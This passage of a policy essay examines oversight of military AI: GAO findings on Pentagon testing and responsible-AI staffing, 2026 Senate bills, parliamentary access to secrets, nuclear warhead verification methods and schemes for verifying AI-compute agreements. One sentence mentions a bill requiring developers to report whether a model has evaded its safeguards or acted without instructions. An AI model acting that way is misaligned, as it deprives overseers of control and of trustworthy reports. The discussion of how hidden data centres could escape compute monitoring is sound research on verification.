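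GAO did not report a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the reduced office had missed. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the testers who lost their jobs were the people most likely to document such a fault.

### Three people for responsible AI

In October 2026, GAO examined the department's use of AI more directly. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by the previous February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. A 2021 memorandum set six priorities for what the department calls Responsible AI, and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 tasks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the tasks were still unfinished in April 2026.

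The Responsible AI Division, which promotes these priorities, had three employees in February 2026, although it was allowed ten. The armed services and defence agencies are responsible for their own projects, so the division was never supposed to inspect all 378 uses by itself. Its role was to give them expert help and bring them together in a working council. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems they had during that period.

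GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six priorities. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be a good sign because teams are supposed to look for risks. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the priorities. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

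Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work. A survey like this can show whether a team followed a procedure, but someone with access has to test the team's model to find out how often it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

The division's managers told GAO they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. They also said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the division's parent office was restructuring. In August 2025 the department had placed that office under the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held when he later negotiated with Anthropic. A defence official quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* said this would create a "powerful innovation engine" without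 adding layers of review. The move puts the people who are supposed to raise doubts about AI systems under an official whose job is to get those systems into use quickly.

The department agreed to GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but GAO had published the report only eight days earlier.

A change in the meaning of "Responsible AI" may matter more than the vacancies. According to GAO, the term as used in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons fits that definition.

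Hegseth argued in a speech that month that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, good testing helps soldiers learn when to rely on a system and when not to. GAO likewise wrote that careful development helps troops adopt AI quickly and confidently. The two positions conflict less over systems that sort supply orders, where mistakes are easy to correct, than over systems that recommend targets.

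### Complaints and bills in Congress

Congress requested both GAO reviews through Senate reports on the annual defence authorisation bills, but it never requested one of Trailblazer. Some legislators think the Pentagon is making other information harder to use. In February 2026 the Senate Budget Committee complained to Hegseth that the department was classifying more of its budget material, according to Legis1 (2026), a political news and data service. The committee's letter said that in earlier years only intelligence and certain sensitive programmes had needed classified spending plans.

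Legislators who are entitled to see a classified plan have to read it in a secure room, with help only from cleared staff. They cannot show it to an outside engineer or quote it when they question an official in public. Classification can therefore weaken oversight even when every entitled legislator receives the document.

Two bills from 2026 would give overseers more information. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one of them, S. 4656, in June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) covers "high-consequence" uses of AI, such as support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations outside the department's own networks and some analysis of people inside the United States. Before a system's first use in real operations, an official at or above the rank of under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested it realistically,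 recorded its known weaknesses, prepared ways to override it and arranged to keep logs.

The Secretary would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days in advance, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would include a summary of the tests and the names of the people accountable for the system. This would be an improvement, because Congress does not require either in the annual reports it receives on special access programmes.

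The notice requirement may have a gap because it applies to the first deployment of a "category" of application. After the Secretary reported that the department was using AI to support lethal targeting, officials might argue that a different model doing the same job needed no new notice. Congress could close this gap by requiring a new notice whenever the department replaces the model or substantially changes its task. The umbrellas in the Pentagon's special access procedure leave a similar gap.

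*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the second bill, a proposal from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks that would apply to developers with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These developers would have to tell the department who has access to their models' weights, how they protect those weights, and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours and a serious vulnerability within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

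These reports would help the Pentagon evaluate models it did not build. They would be less useful for overseeing the Pentagon itself, because they go to the department and mainly cover the companies' conduct. A developer in Anthropic's position also could not report misuse on a classified network, because it would not see the misuse.

Congress can also use the defence authorisation act. The 2026 act requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do the work the law assigns it. The signatories of the August letter said the department was not complying.

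### What other parliaments may see

Most other democracies give their legislators less access to current operations than the United States does. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares oversight bodies in six countries to see which could lawfully receive notice within 72 hours of a government's decision to deploy an autonomous cyber weapon (software that can attack without a person approving each target).

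| Country | Oversight body | Right to secret material | Main obstacle to such a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | May not review particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
| Britain | Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the Prime Minister must normally agree that the operation is over |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | No access to current operations or the government's instructions for them |
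| Germany | Parliamentary Oversight Panel | The government must inform it, but may sometimes refuse | Covers the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | Standing Committee on Defence | No | No legal right to classified operational briefings |
| United States | Congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Military cyber operations follow separate rules |

Under present law, only the American committees could receive the notice, and only for covert action by intelligence agencies. The Pentagon briefs the defence committees once a quarter on all its military cyber operations, but it must tell them within 48 hours about certain raids and strikes aimed at a particular person. A quarterly briefing may omit the decision to release a single autonomous program, which could have finished its task weeks earlier.

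Governments gave legislators access to secrets partly in return for a promise not to interfere in operations under way. This bargain is reasonable because a committee that learns of a raid beforehand can leak it, and a commander should not have to defend a plan to politicians while carrying it out. But an autonomous weapon may operate for months, so a committee that has to wait for the operation to end may wait too long.

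Canada has a more flexible rule. Its committee may examine any national security activity unless it is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can review the activity once it ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start, so that someone outside the government knows there is something to review later.

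The comparison depends on the researchers' reading of the statutes. They had three copies of a language model repeat the classification, and the copies' answers exactly matched the researchers' in only 53% of cases. The copies did agree that just one of the six bodies could receive the notice. A review by lawyers in each country would be a stronger check.

The study also concerns individual operations, which are a small part of what overseers might want to know about military AI. A committee barred from examining current operations could still ask how the army chose a model or how often the model was wrong in tests. The British committee was able to criticise the Huawei inspection centre in 2013, while the centre was operating, because the centre was a standing arrangement and not a secret mission.

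### Which limit matters most

One way to find the most important limit on an inspector is to imagine relaxing each limit in turn and compare how much more the inspector could learn. For a parliamentary committee in Canberra or Paris that wants to examine a particular cyber operation, the most important limit is legal access. Hiring more staff would not help, because the law would still bar the committee from examining the operation.

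In the United States, staff is the tighter limit on weapons testing. If Congress required DOT&E to oversee all of the roughly 110 fast-track efforts, its list would grow from 173 to about 268, slightly more than in 2024. But it would have 45 civilian posts for the work instead of 126. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. DOT&E would need more people and secure rooms to do much more than add these programmes to its list.

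Testers also need expertise in the technology they are testing. Someone who has spent a career testing ships cannot quickly become an expert on electronic warfare or language models. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon define and identify its AI workforce, and in October it asked Congress to consider requiring the department to do so. Until the department knows which employees have AI skills, it cannot tell how many more it needs.

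Time also limits oversight, though this constraint is partly self-imposed. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the review of responsible AI in 2024, and GAO published it in October 2026. In between, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and lined up eight other suppliers. GAO completed its audit of DOT&E in only about six months, so reviewers can sometimes keep up if legislators ask early and keep the question narrow.

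The Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people, but its managers chose not to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation, so its main problem was the low priority the department gave its work. Better access laws would not change that, and GAO can only make recommendations. According to Senator Warren's letter, by August 2026 the department had carried out none of the 13 recommendations on weapons testing GAO had made the previous December. Congress can attach conditions to the Pentagon's funding, as it did with Trailblazer in 2003, but the NSA kept that programme going for another three years.

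## Verifying facts about a secret system without seeing inside it

Legislators and auditors can get clearance to examine their own country's weapons, but foreign inspectors usually cannot. Two rivals that agree to limit a secret technology therefore need another way to check on each other. Nuclear scientists have worked on this problem for more than thirty years. An inspector who watches a country dismantle a warhead has to be confident that the warhead is real without learning how to build one.

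American and Russian negotiators mostly avoided the difficulty by counting missiles and bombers instead of examining warheads. New START, their last treaty, expired in February 2026. It covered long-range weapons ready for use, but not stored warheads or short-range weapons. A treaty covering those would probably need inspectors to examine the warheads themselves. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state had yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another. The methods for doing so have therefore been tested only in laboratories and exercises.

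### The information barrier

An information barrier is a device that makes a secret measurement and shows only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. According to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), no nuclear-armed state had worked with a state without nuclear weapons in this field before. Their device recorded the energies of the gamma rays from a sealed container and compared them with those of the material the host had declared. It then lit a green or red lamp and deleted the data.

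They tested two prototypes in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise with two invented countries. "Torland" had promised to dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs and invited inspectors from "Luvania" to follow one of them. To reduce the risk of giving away real secrets, Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the country without bombs. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

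The inspectors used the barrier four times as the hosts took the bomb apart, and it confirmed the material each time. Between measurements they relied on seals, which they marked with glitter set in glue and photographed. Because the glitter fell at random, they could detect a substituted seal by comparing photographs. But some of the seals started to peel off the painted walls during the exercise, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

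Both teams ended the exercise highly confident that they had met their obligations. But the inspectors knew only that the containers held something with the right kind of radiation, and they had no proof that the object they had followed had ever been an Odin bomb. Specialists call this the initialization problem, and the exercise was not designed to solve it.

A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, went less smoothly. The hosts put security first and would not share building plans or discuss how the storage container was made. The Norwegian inspectors could not identify the routes someone might use to remove material, and left with an incomplete understanding of the building.

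The partners improved the device and in 2012 tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The improved device checked whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium was above an agreed threshold without showing the ratio, which a nuclear power may regard as secret. In 2015 the partners still called it a research tool and said several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection.

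### Trusting the device

The host worries that the device will record too much, so it certifies that the device leaks nothing. The inspector worries that the host has rigged the device to show a passing result, so the inspector authenticates it, confirming that it works as designed and that its readings are genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston use these standard terms, "certification" and "authentication", in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

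The two checks interfere with each other. The device probably stays with the host before an inspection, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it. The host also has good reason not to let the inspector take the device apart once it has measured a warhead. Britain and Norway thought inspectors could examine every module afterwards except the one that had processed the data, which they would most want to see.

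Designing the device together helps, but each side still has to confirm that the finished device matches the design, much as the inspectors in Banbury had to match Huawei's source code to its installed software. This is close to impossible with a modern chip. Kowitt and colleagues point out that its parts are far too small to show up in X-ray images.

One solution is to use much simpler electronics. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, an early home-computer processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers had no idea that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have hidden anything in it to subvert an inspection.

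Kowitt and colleagues replaced the processor with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, any of which an inspector can X-ray or take apart. A generator fires bursts of neutrons through the object at a detector two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so the arrival time shows a neutron's energy. Uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, strongly absorbs neutrons that arrive about 56 microseconds after the burst. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive around then and compares them with those from a later period, when uranium has no such effect. It discards the rest, so the inspector sees two totals and no detailed picture.

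The ratio of the first total to the second was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference was six times the measurement's uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also described how a host could guard against a doctored device. Suppose the inspectors supply ten copies, and the host takes eight apart and keeps two for the inspection. If the inspectors had tampered with two of the ten, the chance that the host kept exactly those two would be 1 in 45.

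The test objects were thin plates, which are much simpler than a warhead. The neutron generator was also unreliable, so the main result uses only the two days when it ran steadily. The circuit is still easier to trust than a modern computer would be, but someone has to physically adjust or rebuild it to change what it measures.

### The zero-knowledge method

Even a perfect information barrier briefly records the secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording it at all. It borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a claim is true without revealing anything else.

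In their earlier paper, Glaser and colleagues explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags holding the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts equal, randomly chosen numbers of marbles into the two buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, he can be confident that the bags match too. He cannot work out how many marbles were in the bags because he never learned how many were already in the buckets.

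For warheads, the 2014 method replaces the random number with a chosen one. When a host fires neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors, denser parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a secret picture of the inside. To hide this picture, the host exposes each detector before the inspection, out of the inspectors' sight, to just enough neutrons to make up for those the warhead will block.

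Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 counts. A detector behind a thick part would count 700, so the host preloads it with 500. One behind a thin part would count 1,000, so the host preloads it with 200. When the inspectors measure a genuine warhead, both detectors finish at about 1,200, as they would if nothing had stood in the beam. If someone has removed material from the thick part, more neutrons get through and the first detector finishes too high.

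The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A detector that should count 1,200 neutrons will typically be off by about 35, the square root of 1,200. If the preload were exactly 500 every time, only the other 700 counts would vary, and an inspector who repeated the measurement could work out the 700 from the size of the variation. But the host makes the preload with neutrons too, so it varies in the same way, and the total at every detector varies as a count of 1,200 should.

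A host could still try to present a fake warhead with a preload made to match it. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a reference warhead that they have good reason to believe is real, perhaps because they chose it themselves from a deployed missile. The host supplies a preloaded set of detectors for each object, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on which object. A host with one real warhead, one fake and a preload for each has a 50% chance of passing one round and a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of passing five. Glaser (2015), in a talk at Los Alamos, put the inspectors' confidence after five rounds at 95%.

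Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a fake warhead does not cancel its preload and the inspectors see part of the difference. The reference warhead also partly solves the initialization problem, but only if the host lets the inspectors choose it and they can track it afterwards.

### The bubble experiment

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The detectors were seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets, some of which turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck. The tubes had no electronics to tamper with, and the bubbles stayed in place, so a host could preload the tubes with bubbles.

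Aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood stood in for the warhead. The researchers exposed each arrangement ten times and added up the bubbles in each of the seven tubes, aiming for a total of 1,191 per tube. They then scored how far the seven totals were from 1,191, allowing for random variation. A matching object should score about 7 on average.

| Object tested | Score | Chance that a matching object would score at least this high |
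|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right sides swapped | 453.4 | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | About 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method clearly caught three of the four fakes, but an inspector strict enough to reject the aluminium one would also reject about one genuine object in 77. Philippe and colleagues suggested repeating the test in such cases. Counting more neutrons would also help, since random variation becomes smaller relative to the total. The experiment showed that the principle works, but it used no nuclear material and measured each object from only one angle, at one neutron energy. A real warhead would be a much harder test.

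### From warheads to AI chips

Two governments that agreed to limit AI training would face a similar problem. Each would want to know that the other's chips were not training a prohibited model, but neither would want to reveal its own models or data. Chips are in one way harder to verify than warheads, because a chip can switch tasks in an instant while a warhead stays the same during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need evidence of what a chip has been doing over time.

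In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) made an early and influential proposal for gathering this evidence. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model, the developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would monitor chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of chips.

Inspectors would start with an inventory of chips, which is easier to compile because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later confirm that it was where its owner said, by visiting or by timing its replies to a server.

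Inspectors would then need a log of what the chips did. A developer trains a model in many small steps, each using some data to adjust the model's weights. From time to time, the chip could save the weights and calculate their hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one weight changes. The chip would then sign the hash with a secret key stored inside the chip. Inspectors could keep the signed hash without learning anything useful about the weights, and the developer could not later substitute a different model.

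Finally, the inspector would choose a stretch of the log to check. The developer would supply the weights saved at the start of that stretch, with the data and settings, and a trusted computer would repeat the training steps. If the log is accurate, this should produce the weights saved at the end. The match may not be exact, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the check has to allow small differences or control the order of the arithmetic.

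The trusted computer is another information barrier, since it handles the secret weights and data and should reveal only whether they match. The best solution from nuclear verification is hardware simple enough to check by hand, but that cannot work here because a processor with 4,200 transistors cannot repeat the training of a frontier model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification so that no single device has to be trusted completely. Some use security features inside the chips. Others use separate equipment, such as network taps between chips and simple analog sensors that measure the chips' activity, and the rest depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If three independent checks would each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. This works only if the checks really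 are independent, and three devices from the same untrustworthy manufacturer might all fail together.

Other researchers want to build enforcement of the rules into the chips, using what they call hardware-enabled mechanisms or guarantees. Under one proposal, offline licensing, a chip would work only while it had a valid permit, which its owner could install without connecting the chip to the internet. Inspectors would have less to do, but whoever issued the permits would gain a great deal of power over everyone else's chips.

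Koopmanschap and Barten think that a combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, chip features and repeated training would be technically sufficient for sites that inspectors know about. They acknowledge that practical details and cost reductions still need work. Some parts exist, such as NVIDIA's optional location software, but no one has built the complete scheme. Britain and Norway, by contrast, tested their prototypes in a full mock inspection.

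### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors could not examine every chip in a large data centre, so they would choose some at random. If 1% of the chips are non-compliant, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all compliant is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one non-compliant chip, this number must be no more than 0.05, which takes at least 299 checks. A laboratory looking for one swapped chip in a hundred therefore has to take apart about 300.

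The number of checks depends on the share of chips that break the rule and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. For a fleet of a million chips, the figures are:

| Share breaking the rule | Chips breaking the rule | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

Sampling therefore works well against large violations but badly against small ones. Unreliable checks also increase the number needed. If a check recognises a violation only half the time, inspectors looking for a violation involving 1% of the chips need 598 checks instead of 299. They must also keep their choices unpredictable, since a host who knew which chips they would examine could make sure those chips complied with the rules.

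The same calculation applies to the training log. If the developer divides a training run into 10,000 equal segments and has falsified 1% of them, repeating a random sample of 299 gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. This would take about 3% of the original run's computing power, which a developer might well accept. But inspectors can sample only the chips and logs they know about.

### Finding an undeclared military data centre

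An army could train a prohibited model in an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such sites the part of verification most likely to fail, because the other parts deal with chips that inspectors already know exist.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) notes that even public satellite pictures show the power lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power.

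Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the equipment that sites of different sizes would need:

| H100 chips | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary commercial air conditioning |

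Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10,000 chips. In a test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They note that this is only one study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. False alarms could also overwhelm analysts, as they could with OpenAI's classifiers, since wrongly flagging 1% of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads.

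Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and US officials have identified 137 of them in the United States alone. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and probably left out some Chinese ones. Inspectors could plausibly look into that many sites, but not into the millions of customers that use a tenth of a megawatt.

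Chip sales provide different evidence. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a very loose limit, since a million chips would fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is or how it is being used.

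People who work on a secret project may be the best source of information about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, and interviews with researchers and people close to them. It compares this with how intelligence agencies have uncovered secret weapons programmes, but warns that AI research is harder to detect because its only noticeable physical footprint is a relatively small number of chips. Scientists' publications can also help, as they did with China's unannounced supercomputers, but a military laboratory can forbid its staff to publish.

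All of this evidence is harder to get when the owner is a government. A government can close its airspace to inspection flights, withhold electricity records and prosecute informants. Thomas Drake faced up to 35 years in prison after talking to an American journalist, and an engineer who talked to a foreign inspector could expect harsher punishment. Satellites are the main exception, because other countries can use them without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a cluster as large as 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they do not rule it out.

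How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. The proposals they reviewed would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a site keeps its chips 40% busy, which is an assumption, the time it needs to reach each limit is:

| Limit in operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 month | 3 days |
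| 10^25 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10^27 | 80 years | 8 years |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the strictest limit in a month, but would be almost useless for breaking the loosest. As chips improve, a site of that size will come closer to breaking the loosest limit too. Developers are also learning to get the same abilities from less computing, which would push negotiators towards stricter limits that are harder to verify.

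### Would armed forces accept inspection?

Military officials have good reason to fear that inspectors would learn too much. A copied set of weights would give a rival the whole model, whereas a glimpse of a warhead reveals only part of the design. Harmless facts can also become sensitive when enough of them are combined, as the hosts in the 2009 exercise realised. Advocates of inspection can answer that those hosts were satisfied they had protected their secrets. They had covered sensitive objects, lent the inspectors clothing and numbered notepads, and reviewed the notes before anyone left. Inspectors of AI chips could work under similar rules and take away only hashes and test results.

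But the 2010 exercise showed how easily such precautions can defeat the purpose of an inspection. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the inspectors and the host should agree on detailed procedures long before a visit, and that the host may have to disclose some classified facts, such as how it guards a building, and then change those arrangements. A military data centre could likewise disclose its floor plan and change it afterwards, but it probably could not do this with its model weights.

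A government may also distrust the hardware. China has already accused NVIDIA of putting back doors in its chips, and would have little reason to trust a monitoring feature designed in California. The United States would be equally suspicious of a Chinese one. Separate monitoring devices could ease this problem if both sides designed them together and took apart randomly chosen copies to inspect them. A simple power meter can show convincingly that a chip is switched off, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a site as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. However, this option would be of little use to an army that needs its chips.

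The most serious objection is that governments will exempt classified work. The European Union's AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess legal obstacles or sovereignty questions, so their confidence about known sites depends on governments letting inspectors in.

Negotiators could limit the size of an exemption for secret computing instead of refusing one. A government might declare how many chips it keeps for secret work and let inspectors check that number and the site's power supply, but not what the chips compute. If the agreement banned only training runs above 10^27 operations, each side could keep several thousand uninspected chips without much risk. With a limit of 10^24, even 1,000 chips would be too many. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to something similar when they counted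 missiles without examining the warheads.
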